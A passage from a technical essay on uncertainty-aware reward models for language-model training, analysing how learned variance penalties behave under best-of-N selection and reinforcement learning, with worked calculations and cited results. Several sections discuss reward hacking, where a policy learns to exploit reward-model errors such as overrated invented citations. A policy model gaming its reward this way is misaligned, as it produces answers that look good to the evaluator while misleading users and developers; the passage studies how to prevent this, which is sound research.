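The votes on a single pair determine at most the win probability, which depends on the variances only through their sum. In the example above, the variances sum to 5. Assigning all 5 to answer 1 gives penalized rewards of 2 and 2, while assigning all 5 to answer 2 gives 3 and 1, and the likelihood doesn't change. Penalizing the standard deviation instead of the variance doesn't help. With k = 0.5, answer 1 wins by 2 to 1.5 under the original variances, but loses by about 1.9 to 2 if all the variance belongs to it.

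Collecting more answers per prompt helps, because judges can compare K answers in K(K − 1)/2 different pairs. The K answers have 2K means and standard deviations, but comparisons don't determine the shift or the scale, which leaves 2K − 2 unknowns. Three answers give only three probabilities for four unknowns, while four answers give six probabilities for six unknowns. A developer therefore needs at least four answers to a prompt, with enough votes on every pair. Most prompts in the training data of Khorasani and colleagues have only one pair. As with single ratings, the reward model has to make up for this by treating similar answers alike, in this case across different prompts.

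The count also assumes that judges' values follow a normal distribution. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant was worth 5 points to 20% of students and −0.5 to the rest, for a mean of 0.6. If it were worth only 1 point to the 20%, the mean would be −0.2, but the votes would still be 80 to 20 against mentioning it. A Thurstone model fitted to these votes gives the omission the higher mean in both cases, because in that model the answer with more votes always has the higher mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, without an assumption about the distribution, even unlimited votes on every pair can't always show which answer has the higher average value.

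### How much PURM's fixed noise settles

The Bradley-Terry curve in PURM is equivalent to adding random noise of a known size to the difference in rewards. This noise has a logistic distribution, a bell-like curve, with variance π²/3, or about 3.3. Because training can't rescale it, it provides a fixed unit, and multiplying the means and standard deviations by c does change the win probabilities. For the two answers in the example, the change is small:

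| Factor c | Answer 1 wins, Thurstone | Answer 1 wins, PURM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3% | 63.8% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 66.1% |
| 4 | 67.3% | 66.9% |

As c grows, the learned variances become much larger than the fixed noise, and the PURM probability approaches 67.3%. Distinguishing 63.8% from 66.1% by two standard errors would take roughly 1,800 votes on this pair. A large dataset can pool that much information across pairs, but comparisons only weakly determine the scale when the variances are large.

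Even with the fixed noise, one win probability doesn't determine both the mean difference and the variance. A mean difference of 1 with a total variance of 5 gives 63.8%, and so does a mean difference of 0.57 with no variance. PURM thus removes the exact freedom to rescale but still needs several comparisons per answer to determine the variance. Sun and colleagues themselves argue that a standard deviation means little except relative to the differences between means, and they penalize a measure of overlap between reward distributions instead.

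### Collapse when the model orders every pair correctly

Sun and colleagues use the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve to explain how PURM learns a variance from votes. The curve bends downwards (is concave) for positive differences and upwards (is convex) for negative ones. Averaging over a spread of differences therefore lowers the predicted probability of the observed vote if the model gives the preferred answer the higher mean, and raises it if the model gives that answer the lower mean. The table shows this for a mean difference of 2 points.

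| | Probability of the vote, no variance | Probability, total variance 20 | Loss, no variance | Loss, total variance 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model orders the pair correctly | 88% | 66% | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Model orders the pair wrongly | 12% | 34% | 2.13 | 1.08 |

Each correctly ordered pair pushes both answers' variances down, and each wrongly ordered pair pushes them up. This also holds for the Thurstone likelihood. If many judges vote on a pair, the upward and downward pushes cancel when the predicted probability that one answer is preferred equals the share of judges who prefer it.

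With one vote per pair, a flexible network may learn to order every training pair correctly, in which case the data are called separable. Training then always pushes the variance down. In the Thurstone model, a mean difference of 1 with a total standard deviation of 1 gives a loss of 0.17. Halving the standard deviation cuts the loss to 0.02, and halving it again makes the loss almost zero. In PURM, removing the variance turns the model into an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, whose loss keeps falling as the means move apart. Neither loss has a minimum on such data, so where training ends depends on regularization or early stopping.

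This collapse is milder than the one with ratings. Unlike the Gaussian NLL, the loss on a vote can't fall below zero, so the gradient on the variance shrinks as the fit improves. The collapse can still make predictions badly overconfident. If a quarter of judges disagree with the recorded vote and the model predicts that vote with 98% confidence, its average loss on new votes is about 1.0, compared with 0.56 at 75% confidence.

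A single pass through the data also helps keep the variance from shrinking too far here, because the model often orders new pairs wrongly. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary Bradley-Terry models agreed with individual judges on only about two thirds of held-out votes, so in a single pass perhaps a third of votes would push the variance up. They trained for up to ten passes, chose the best checkpoint on development data, and added 0.1 to every predicted standard deviation for stability, so none could fall below 0.1.

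As with ratings, training changes the variance in the same way whether the judges disagree or the model hasn't yet learned to tell the answers apart. To test whether PURM detects noisy labels, Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the votes in the training data. The model's average uncertainty rose until about half the votes were reversed, then fell as the reversed preference became the consistent one. Ensembles of reward models didn't show this pattern. The test shows that PURM responds to label noise, but it is weaker evidence about the variance head, because their overlap measure also rises when the predicted means move closer together. Noisy votes would bring the means closer even in an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

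### What repeated votes add

Some datasets have several votes per pair. MultiPref has four judges for each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of 12,000. Instead of training on the majority's choice, a developer can train on the share of judges who chose each answer, which is called a soft label. If the share is p and the model predicts P, the loss is

−p log P − (1 − p) log(1 − P)

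which is lowest at P = p. A pair that splits three to one therefore prevents the collapse described above, because predicting 99% costs about 1.16 and predicting 75% costs 0.56.

Small panels still produce many unanimous pairs, which push the variance down. If 90% of people prefer one answer, four judges will agree about 66% of the time. When each pair has only one vote, *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) offers a substitute for a panel by repeatedly replacing the labels with the model's own predicted probabilities, so that rarely seen pairs change the rewards little. This may limit overconfidence, but it adds no information about how many judges would disagree.

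More importantly, soft labels only measure the win probabilities more precisely. The original and doubled values in the earlier example predict the same probability, so even a million votes on that pair couldn't distinguish them.

Repeated votes also don't reveal disagreement that affects both answers equally. Suppose judges' reactions to two similar refusals each have a standard deviation of 2 because some judges dislike all refusals. If the reactions have a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a standard deviation of √(4 + 4 − 7.2), or about 0.9, and judges may largely agree on which refusal is better. A model that assumes independent reactions would assign each refusal a small variance, though each one is divisive. Zhang and colleagues address this by including a correlation in the likelihood and setting it from the share of judges who called the pair a tie.

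### Votes with a strength

Judges in MultiPref also recorded ties and whether their preferred answer was slightly or significantly better. Zhang and colleagues built these ratings into their likelihood with fixed cut-points. A difference in rewards below 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. These cut-points fix the scale. The next table shows this for two cases with the same binary win probability of 84%.

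| Vote | Mean difference 1, standard deviation 1 | Mean difference 2, standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 significantly better | 31% | 60% |
| Answer 1 slightly better | 38% | 17% |
| Tie | 24% | 12% |
| Answer 2 slightly better | 6% | 7% |
| Answer 2 significantly better | 1% | 4% |

With enough graded votes on one pair of answers, a developer could determine the mean difference and the total variance, but not how much of the variance comes from each answer. The scale is meaningful only to the extent that every judge uses "slightly" for the same range of differences.

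In the experiments, the means from the plain Thurstone likelihood agreed with individual judges only 53.3% of the time on MultiPref and 57.4% on HelpSteer2. The version with graded votes and correlations reached 66.4% and 68.4%, about the same as a Bradley-Terry model. That version changed several things at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to the cut-points alone. Fang and colleagues found the Thurstone likelihood about as accurate as Bradley-Terry when trained on soft labels, so the poor accuracy isn't inherent to the likelihood.

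Khorasani and colleagues work out when known strengths can determine a separate scale for each prompt. They study direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In their model, each comparison has a score

(difference in rewards − margin) / scale

where the margin is a known number that depends on the strength of the preference. They prove that the scores determine the scale unless one can assign a number h to each answer such that every margin equals h(preferred) − h(rejected). Suppose A beats B with a margin of 1, B beats C with a margin of 1, and A beats C with a margin of 2. Setting h to 2, 1 and 0 reproduces all three margins, so the scale stays undetermined. If the last margin were 3, adding the first two scores and subtracting the third would cancel the rewards and leave 1/scale.

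A single pair with one margin always has such an h, so one comparison can't determine a prompt's scale. The theorem also assumes the scores are known, but real data contain only votes. Khorasani and colleagues fit one network that predicts the scale from features of the prompt, keep its output between ½ and 2, and force its geometric mean over prompts to equal 1. They caution that the estimated scale may reflect ambiguous prompts, difficult tasks or errors in their auxiliary models as well as noise in the judgments.

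### Two anchor labels

Fang and colleagues remove the ambiguity with labels on single answers. Each answer gets two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, which record whether its value exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. Together they give a grade of bad, normal or good. In the Thurstone model, the probability that an answer's value exceeds a threshold τ is Φ((μ − τ)/σ).

Two such probabilities determine the mean and the standard deviation. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the two probabilities. Then μ − τ₁ = σz₁ and μ − τ₂ = σz₂. Subtracting one equation from the other eliminates μ and gives

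σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)  and  μ = τ₁ + σz₁

For example, suppose the thresholds are 1 and 4, and an answer exceeds them with probabilities of 84.1% and 30.9%. Then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −0.5, so σ = 3/1.5 = 2 and μ = 1 + 2 = 3. These are the original values for answer 1 in the scaling example. With the doubled values, the probabilities would be 89.4% and 69.1%, so the anchors distinguish the two cases. One threshold wouldn't be enough, because z₁ = 1 also fits a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 1.

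The proof uses no comparisons. Anchors solve the problem by adding coarse ratings, and comparisons then help estimate the rewards more accurately. The solution also assumes a normal distribution, and two probabilities aren't enough to test that assumption. In the Pell Grant example with thresholds of 0 and 1, 20% of students value the mention above each threshold, so z₁ = z₂ and the formula divides by zero.

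If the thresholds are very close together, the second label adds little to the first, and if they are extreme, nearly every answer gets the same label. Fang and colleagues also prove that the estimated means and standard deviations approach the true ones as the data grow, at a rate set by the smaller of the comparison and anchor datasets. The guaranteed rate is slow when the representation has many dimensions. With ten dimensions and moderately smooth functions (smoothness index 2), halving the error takes about 128 times as much data, and language models' representations have thousands of dimensions.

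They tested the method in a simulation. Prompts and answers were random lists of ten numbers, and fixed nonlinear functions set each answer's true mean and its standard deviation, which ranged from 0.01 to 3. They drew five or ten votes per pair (the paper gives both numbers) and trained small networks on 10,000 examples, repeating the experiment with 20 random seeds. Only the network with anchors recovered both the means and the standard deviations. It kept its advantage even when they randomly replaced up to 40% of the anchor labels with wrong ones.

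### Who supplies the anchors

The simulation drew each anchor label from the answer's true distribution of values. For real text, Fang and colleagues used scores from an existing reward model, Skywork, or from one of two DeepSeek language models acting as judges, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. The theorem treats each label as a fresh judgment, so a divisive answer sometimes passes a threshold and sometimes fails it, whereas a model that gives each answer one fixed score always produces the same label. A network that could predict those scores perfectly would fit the anchor labels best with a variance near zero, even for an answer that splits human judges. Soft labels on comparisons work against this, but the variance still partly measures how hard the scores are to predict.

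The reward model also learns the supplier's mistakes. If the supplier overrates answers with invented citations, it will usually label them "good", which raises the predicted mean but shouldn't raise the variance. The simulation corrupts labels at random, so it doesn't test the effect of errors that all point in the same direction.

Anchors improved accuracy in many experiments. The next table shows results for 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref and tested on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

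| Reward model | Accuracy | Accuracy of the anchor supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | – |
| Thurstone, no anchors | 73.2% | – |
| Thurstone, Skywork anchors | 82.1% | 93.1% |
| Thurstone, DeepSeek-V4-Pro anchors | 78.4% | 86.1% |
| Thurstone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors | 80.4% | 81.7% |

Every supplier was more accurate than the reward models trained without anchors, so some of the gain may come from copying a better judge rather than from fixing the scale. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained on another dataset with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors scored 83.8%, above its supplier. But none of the baselines received the anchor labels. Training an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with the same extra labels would show how much the variance contributes. Anchors also made little difference for models with 8 billion parameters trained on HelpSteer2,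 where accuracy was 88.2% without anchors and between 87.6% and 88.8% with them.

Fang and colleagues also report that the predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated without anchors and less so with them. This matters for the penalty because, if the standard deviation were an exact linear function of the mean, subtracting a multiple of it would either leave the ranking unchanged, give every answer the same score or reverse the ranking. A common shift or scaling wouldn't change the correlation, so it can't explain it. Different scales for different prompts, or the difficulty of assigning a pair's variance to one of its answers, are more likely causes.

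A developer who wants the variance to reflect human disagreement can ask several people to grade each answer. Human ratings seem to help. On HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues trained one model on the judges' individual ratings from 1 to 5, and it detected disagreement with an AUROC of 0.648. Their mean-and-variance model, trained on graded comparisons, had an AUROC of 0.582.

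## What selecting for a high penalized reward does to the variance estimate

The fifth premise is that the predicted variance stays informative on the answers an optimizer selects. Selection works against this even if a developer has solved all the earlier problems, so that squared errors match the predicted variances on fresh answers from the starting policy. An answer is most likely to be selected when its predicted mean is too high and its predicted variance is too low.

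### Calibrated on average, wrong about the winner

Suppose the true quality of answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the variance head predicts 0.25 for every answer. For 99% of the answers, the reward model's signed error is random with a variance of 0.16. The other 1% contain a phrase that makes the reward model overrate them by 3 points. The average squared error is 0.99 × 0.16 + 0.01 × 9, or about 0.25, so the predicted variance passes the usual calibration check.

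If best-of-N chooses among 1,000 answers, about ten of them contain the phrase. The highest score among these averages about 4.5, compared with about 3.5 among the rest. Best-of-N therefore usually selects an overrated answer containing the phrase, with a squared error 36 times the predicted variance. The top scorer with the phrase has an expected quality of about 1.5, compared with about 3.0 for the top scorer without it. The penalty doesn't change which answer is selected, because it is the same for every answer.

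More data doesn't necessarily solve this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example of choosing a number t between 0 and 1. In one version, the true value rises in a straight line to 1 at t = 0.99, then drops to 0 at t = 1. A straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited data spread evenly over the range, has a mean squared error of only 0.0033. But an optimizer using this line picks t = 1, where the predicted value is 0.995 and the true value is 0. If the predicted variance were 0.0033 everywhere, this error would be 17 standard deviations. A variance head could account for the error only if it were flexible enough to predict a higher variance in just the last hundredth of the range.

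Refitting the line on fresh data gives the same line, so a second model trained independently would make the same false prediction. Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one, and standard methods still estimated employment gains of around 60%. A developer who judges a penalized policy by the reward model's own means and variances risks the same mistake, because calibration on the old policy's answers doesn't measure the average signed error on the new policy's answers, which is the error that matters.

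Calibration checks also tend to mix prompts, whereas best-of-N compares answers to a single prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how much this can matter for scores. On 5,000 prompts with four answers each, an AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference labels overall, but only 0.27 within a prompt. Choosing the answer the judge scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. A learned variance could fail in the same way. If it is high for hard prompts and low for easy ones, it may track the size of errors well across a dataset but be nearly equal for all the answers to any one prompt, and so have little effect on which answer is chosen.

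### A best-of-100 calculation

A simple model shows what the penalty needs. Let q be an answer's true quality and e its signed error, both normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and independent of each other. The predicted mean is q + e. With a penalty p, the penalized reward is

S = q + e − p

The penalty can be negative here, since adding a constant to every penalty doesn't change the ranking.

The expected highest value among N independent standard normal variables is

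m = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ is the standard normal density. This is a case of the general formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). For N = 100 it gives about 2.51, so the winner's penalized reward is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. When q and S are jointly normal, the best guess of q given S is S × Cov(q, S)/Var(S). The winner's expected quality is therefore

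2.51 × Cov(q, S) / √Var(S)

If the penalty is independent of quality, Cov(q, S) is 1 and only the variance of S matters. Replacing q with e in the same formula gives the winner's expected signed error.

| Penalty p | Penalized reward | Variance of S | Winner's quality | Winner's signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | q + e | 2 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Half the signed error | q + 0.5e | 1.25 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
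| Independent noise with variance 1 | q + e − noise | 3 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Minus half the signed error | q + 1.5e | 3.25 | 1.39 | 2.09 |

Even without a penalty, the winning answer is overrated by 1.77 points, although the errors average zero over all answers. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect, and the 1.77-point figure agrees with a general formula for best-of-N in *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026).

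A random penalty makes the outcome worse because selection partly favors answers that happen to have small penalties. In the third row, the winner's penalty is on average 1.45 below that of a typical answer. If the penalty were a learned variance, the winner would look much safer than the other answers purely by chance.

The last row is the most worrying case, and there is reason to expect it in practice. As with the invented citations, if the network represents an answer like a highly rated one, the answer gets both a high mean and a low variance, so the penalty is smallest where the reward model overrates most.

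The general rule follows from

Var(e − p) = 1 + Var(p) − 2 Cov(p, e)

The penalty p improves the winner exactly when its covariance with the signed error e, Cov(p, e), is greater than half of Var(p). A positive covariance is therefore not enough if the penalty also varies a lot for other reasons.

A developer can shrink a noisy penalty by lowering λ. If p = λu, where u is the predicted variance, the best coefficient is λ = Cov(u, e)/Var(u). The winner's expected quality is then 2.51/√(2 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between u and e. A correlation of 0.3 raises it only from 1.77 to 1.81, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 1.90. At twice the best λ the gain disappears, and beyond that the penalty lowers expected quality. If the correlation is negative, the best λ is negative, so rewarding variance or ignoring it works better than penalizing it.

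The penalty can also depend on quality. Suppose the better answers are more contested or ambitious, like the correct proofs or the answer that mentions the Pell Grant, and that p = 0.5q. The penalized reward is then 0.5q + e, and the winner's expected quality drops to 1.12.

None of this is peculiar to best-of-N. Under the same assumptions, the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective has an expected quality of

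√(2 · KL) × Cov(q, S) / √Var(S)

where KL is the policy's divergence from the reference policy. At a KL of 8, the four penalties in the table give 2.83, 3.58, 2.31 and 2.22. The order is the same, and only the factor in front has changed.

### When a calibrated variance does help

The calculation can undervalue the penalty because a variance predicts the size of an error but not its sign. If the predicted variances are exactly right and the errors average zero at every variance, the covariance between variance and signed error over all answers is zero. The rule above would then treat the variance as noise, even though it can be very useful.

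To see why, keep quality as before, but let the error variance be 0.25 for reliable answers and 4 for unreliable ones. The expected signed error of an answer with predicted mean μ and error variance s² is μs²/(1 + s²). At a predicted mean of 3, the model overrates reliable answers by 0.6 on average and unreliable ones by 2.4. At a predicted mean of −3, it underrates them by the same amounts. Overrating and underrating cancel over all answers, but an optimizer chooses only from the highest-scoring ones.

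With 50 answers of each kind and no penalty, the winner is almost always unreliable and has an expected quality of about 1.0. A penalty with λ = 2 makes the winner almost always reliable and raises its expected quality to 2.0. The relevant covariance is therefore the one among answers to the same prompt that have a real chance of winning. To estimate it, a developer can collect new human ratings of the highest-scoring candidates and check whether the reward model overrates candidates more when their predicted variance is larger.

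*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) fits this account, since its variance-aware method has a larger advantage when the variances differ more between answers. The paper proves that the method lowers the risk of ending up with a policy worse than the starting one. An ordinary policy may still get a higher reward when the reward estimates are accurate.

The right λ depends on how hard the optimizer searches. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study correct and incorrect answers whose scores have two different normal distributions. If the incorrect answers have a lower average score but a wider spread, best-of-N improves at first and then gets worse, because the wider distribution eventually produces the highest score. The changeover happens at roughly

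N = exp((difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²))

Yano and colleagues describe this as an approximate scale, not the exact best N. The same reasoning applies to reliable and unreliable answers, whose predicted means have standard deviations of 1.12 and 2.24, respectively. The penalty separates the two groups' averages by 3.75λ. Their highest penalized rewards become equal at an N of about 4 when λ is 0.5, about 280 when λ is 1, and about six billion when λ is 2. Subtracting the variance thus delays the problem, often for long enough, but unreliable answers still score highest in the limit of large N.

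Pairwise accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, does little to predict this. In the analysis by Yano and colleagues, the chance that a correct answer outscores an incorrect one determines only whether drawing two samples is better than drawing one. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) makes a related point with a simulated reward model that ranks the very best answers in reverse. Policies trained on it can look acceptable at a small KL divergence, but their win rate collapses as the divergence grows.

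The example with two kinds of answers also assumes that the variances remain correct for whatever answers the optimizer finds. This is reasonable for best-of-N from a fixed policy, because the 100 answers come from the distribution on which a developer can check calibration. Reinforcement learning, however, changes the policy in response to earlier scores. Once invented citations have earned a high reward, the policy produces more of them, and the reward model's errors on those answers no longer average zero. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) extends its bounds on overrating to searches of this kind only if the errors stay calibrated given the search's entire history so far.

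### A bound instead of an average

A condition stronger than calibration would survive selection, namely that every answer's penalty is at least as large as the amount by which its reward exceeds its true quality. The selected answer is then at least as good as its penalized reward, however hard the optimizer searched. *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (2026) uses such a one-sided bound in a method for learning treatment rules. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) makes a similar assumption, that a function of the uncertainty limits how wrong the reward can be.

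Likelihood training does not produce such a bound. The Gaussian NLL fits the predicted variance to the average squared error, and even when the predicted normal distribution is exactly right, about 16% of errors are more than one standard deviation above zero.

A valid bound also doesn't guarantee a good choice. Subtracting 100 points from every answer's score would satisfy the condition on almost any scale, but it would leave the ranking unchanged. The bound only guarantees that the winner is worse than the best available answer by at most the best answer's penalty minus its signed error. If the reward model scores the best answer correctly and the penalty on it is 0.2, the winner is at most 0.2 points worse, but with a penalty of 5 the guarantee is nearly useless. The penalty therefore has to be large wherever the model overrates an answer and small on the answers worth choosing.

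### The penalty derived from a worst case

In the worst-case argument by Hahami and colleagues, an adversary changes the predicted reward distribution and is penalized by β times the KL divergence from the original. The adversary's best choice is to multiply the original density by exp(−r/β) and rescale it. For a normal distribution, this lowers the mean but keeps the variance, so the penalized reward μ − σ²/(2β) assumes that the predicted σ² is correct.

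If the adversary lowers the mean by d, the KL divergence is d²/(2σ²), and the expected reward plus the payment is

μ − d + βd²/(2σ²)

This is smallest at d = σ²/β. Substituting that value gives μ − σ²/β + σ²/(2β), which equals μ − σ²/(2β).

For distributions other than the normal, the exact result is −β · log E[exp(−r/β)], known as the entropic risk measure, which depends on more than the mean and variance. An answer whose reward is 4 with probability 90% and 1 with probability 10% has a mean reward of 3.7 and a variance of 0.81. With β = 1, the normal formula gives about 3.30, while the exact expression gives 2.93. A head that outputs only a mean and a variance would therefore penalize this rare but serious failure too little.

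σ² most needs to track epistemic uncertainty when the formula λ = 1/(2β) sets the coefficient. Hahami and colleagues note that tuning λ freely may compensate for variances that are too large or too small, whereas fixing λ at this value makes calibration essential. For instance, the formula cannot correct for variance collapse.

Putting this reward into the solution of the KL-regularized objective shows how sensitive the policy becomes to errors in the variance:

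π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(μ/β − σ²/(2β²))

With β = 0.1, overstating an answer's mean by 0.1 multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.7. Understating its variance by 0.1 multiplies them by e⁵, or about 148. Whenever β is below ½, an error in the variance changes the policy more than an equal error in the mean. The derivation takes the distribution for each answer as given and penalizes the adversary for every departure from it. It doesn't account for the possibility that the optimizer picked the answer because its σ² was too small.

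### PURM's overlap measure

The overlap measure that Sun and colleagues penalize in place of the variance uses the Bhattacharyya coefficient. For two densities f and g, this is the integral of √(f(r)g(r)), which is 1 if they are identical and near 0 if they barely overlap. For two normal distributions it equals

√(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

An answer's uncertainty u is its average overlap with many other answers, and the penalized reward is μ − λu. Sun and colleagues set λ to 10 in their policy training.

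The formula has an awkward consequence for extreme scores. The table compares three answers with one reference distribution that has mean 0, and all the variances are 1. The numbers are calculated from the formula; Sun and colleagues do not report them.

| Predicted mean | Overlap u | Penalized reward, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −10.0 |
| 2 | 0.61 | −4.1 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.9 |

The penalty barely affects the answer with the extreme score, whose lead over the typical answer grows from 6 points to nearly 16. If the reward model has overrated that answer, the penalty makes the error more harmful.

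A larger predicted variance would help here, but not enough. Raising the extreme answer's standard deviation to 3 raises its overlap to 0.31 and lowers its penalized reward to about 2.9, still far above −10. For the answer with mean 0, the same change lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.77, so greater uncertainty reduces its penalty.

Sun and colleagues intend the measure to work this way. They argue that a reward with a large standard deviation may still be "quite certain" if it lies far from the others. This makes sense for deciding which of two answers is better, provided both distributions are right. In overoptimization, the distribution of the high-scoring answer is wrong, so a large distance from the other answers is a reason for suspicion.

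In practice, Sun and colleagues compare each new answer with the latest 1,000,000 answers from policy training instead of one fixed reference. They store each answer's mean and standard deviation, and start applying the penalty once the list exceeds 100 entries. Variation among the reference means weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. If the stored means have a standard deviation of 2 around 0, the overlaps in the table become 0.71, 0.55 and 0.07.

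The window also changes the reference as the policy changes. Suppose the policy starts producing an exploit that scores 6, while the stored answers all score around 0. The first exploiting answers get almost no penalty. When they make up a tenth of the window, a new one has an overlap of about 0.11 and a penalty of 1.1. When they fill the window, the penalty reaches 10, and an answer that scores 8 then gets a lighter penalty than the exploit. The measure can eventually weaken an exploit, but only because it discourages any answers that have recently been common, including good ones.

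The window's length determines how long this takes. A run that samples 1,000 answers per step would need 1,000 steps to fill the window, so the earliest answers could remain in the reference for the whole run. Sun and colleagues still found that the overlap penalty worked better in policy training than a penalty on the standard deviation, so the weakness in the formula does not necessarily determine how well the penalty works in practice.

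### Heavy-tailed errors

The calculations so far mostly assume normal errors, which makes extreme errors very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when they are more common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. The paper proves that if the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

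Such a policy produces extreme answers very rarely. Suppose the chance that an answer scores above t is 1/t³. Answers that score above 100 then average 150, so a policy that produces them 1% of the time gains about 1.5 points on average, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. A policy that produces answers scoring above 10,000 once in 10,000 times gains about the same, at a KL divergence of only about 0.002. If scores followed a standard normal distribution, a policy that scored above 100 in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of about 50. If the extreme scores come from errors, a policy can thus get a very high reward while its true quality remains about the same as the reference policy's.

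When the errors are independent of quality, optimization at worst achieves nothing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, optimization does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a case of the strong form in which large errors occur mainly on low-quality answers. As the required score rises, expected quality falls to its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the errors' tail is lighter. Doubling the required score divides expected quality by 4 if the tail's shape parameter is 3, and by 16 if it is 5.

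A variance penalty could remove a heavy tail from the reward model's errors. If the predicted variance equals the squared error, the penalty is λe², which exceeds the error itself whenever e is greater than 1/λ. With λ = 0.25, an answer overrated by 10 points would lose 25. But if the predicted variance has an upper limit, subtracting it leaves the tail as heavy as before, and the theorem applies to the penalized reward as it did to the ordinary reward. The method of Detlefsen and colleagues has such a limit, because its variance approaches a chosen value far from the data. The penalty therefore protects against heavy-tailed errors only if the variance keeps growing on the most extreme errors, which training data are least likely to contain.

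The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined didn't appear to have this problem. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two reward models, and used one of the models to score another 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, though one of the three tests was ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. Using the best sequence they found 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They caution that a stronger search might find heavier tails.

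Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. Because overoptimization occurs despite light tails, they suspect that errors in real reward models depend on quality.

One of their examples shows how little dependence this takes. Quality is standard normal. Answers with a quality between −1 and 1 have random errors with a variance of 4, and all other answers have no error. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but the noisy answers' scores spread more widely than the other answers' scores. Strong selection therefore picks almost only noisy answers, whose quality can't exceed 1.

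Even a variance head that identified the noisy answers perfectly would not solve this with a fixed λ. It would subtract 4λ from each noisy answer's score, but those scores are more widely spread, so under strong enough selection a noisy answer would still come out on top. Estimating each answer's quality from both its score and its variance would work, because no noisy answer would get an estimate above 1, however high its score. An accurately scored answer of quality 2 would then always rank above the noisy ones.

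## Experiments with variance heads

Researchers have tested learned variances on fixed sets of answers and used them to select answers or train policies. The policy experiments are closer to what a developer needs to know, but they are hard to interpret without knowing what each loss trains the variance head to predict.

### The two losses of URM

Lou and colleagues trained their uncertainty-aware reward model, URM, with two different losses. One is the Gaussian NLL, added up over the qualities that judges rated. The other draws a random reward from the predicted distribution and takes its squared distance from the rating z:

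(μ + ασ − z)², where α is a fresh standard normal number at each draw

Expanding the square gives (μ − z)² + 2ασ(μ − z) + α²σ². Over many draws α averages 0 and α² averages 1, so the expected loss is

(μ − z)² + σ²

This sampled regression loss is, in expectation, the ordinary squared error plus the predicted variance σ², so it is lowest at zero predicted variance whatever the ratings are. If half the judges rate an answer 1 and half rate it 5, the best mean is 3 and the expected loss is 4 + σ². Training pushes the predicted variance towards zero, although the ratings have a variance of 4.

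Lou and colleagues reach the same result in an appendix. They calculate that the derivative of the loss with respect to log σ is 2σ², which is never negative, so training lowers σ on every example. In practice, σ fell to about 0.01, while likelihood training kept the variances at a reasonable size. They conclude that σ no longer models the spread of human preferences and is more of an indicator of the model's confidence and familiarity with the input.

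Only the first half of that conclusion follows from the derivative. The expression 2σ² contains neither the rating nor the model's error, so the variance head gets no information about where the model is wrong. Familiarity with a kind of answer could still affect the variance indirectly. If each kind had its own σ, plain gradient descent would eventually shrink its variance in proportion to one over the number of training steps on that kind, much as the error variance of an average shrinks with the sample size. But all answers share one head and one backbone, so training on common answers also changes the variance of rare ones. In any case, with σ at 0.01 and λ at 0.25, the penalty is 0.000025 points, which is too small to be useful.

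Lou and colleagues therefore use the likelihood version for the experiments that need an uncertainty estimate. They sum the variances of all the rated qualities into one number per answer. But the reward is a weighted sum of the means, so if the qualities are independent, its variance is the sum of each variance times its squared weight. Suppose helpfulness has weight 1 and verbosity has weight 0.2. An answer with variances of 0.5 and 3 on these qualities has a reward variance of 0.62, and an answer with variances of 3 and 0.5 has one of 3.02. URM's measure is 3.5 for both, so it penalizes uncertainty about verbosity as heavily as uncertainty about helpfulness, even when verbosity hardly affects the reward.

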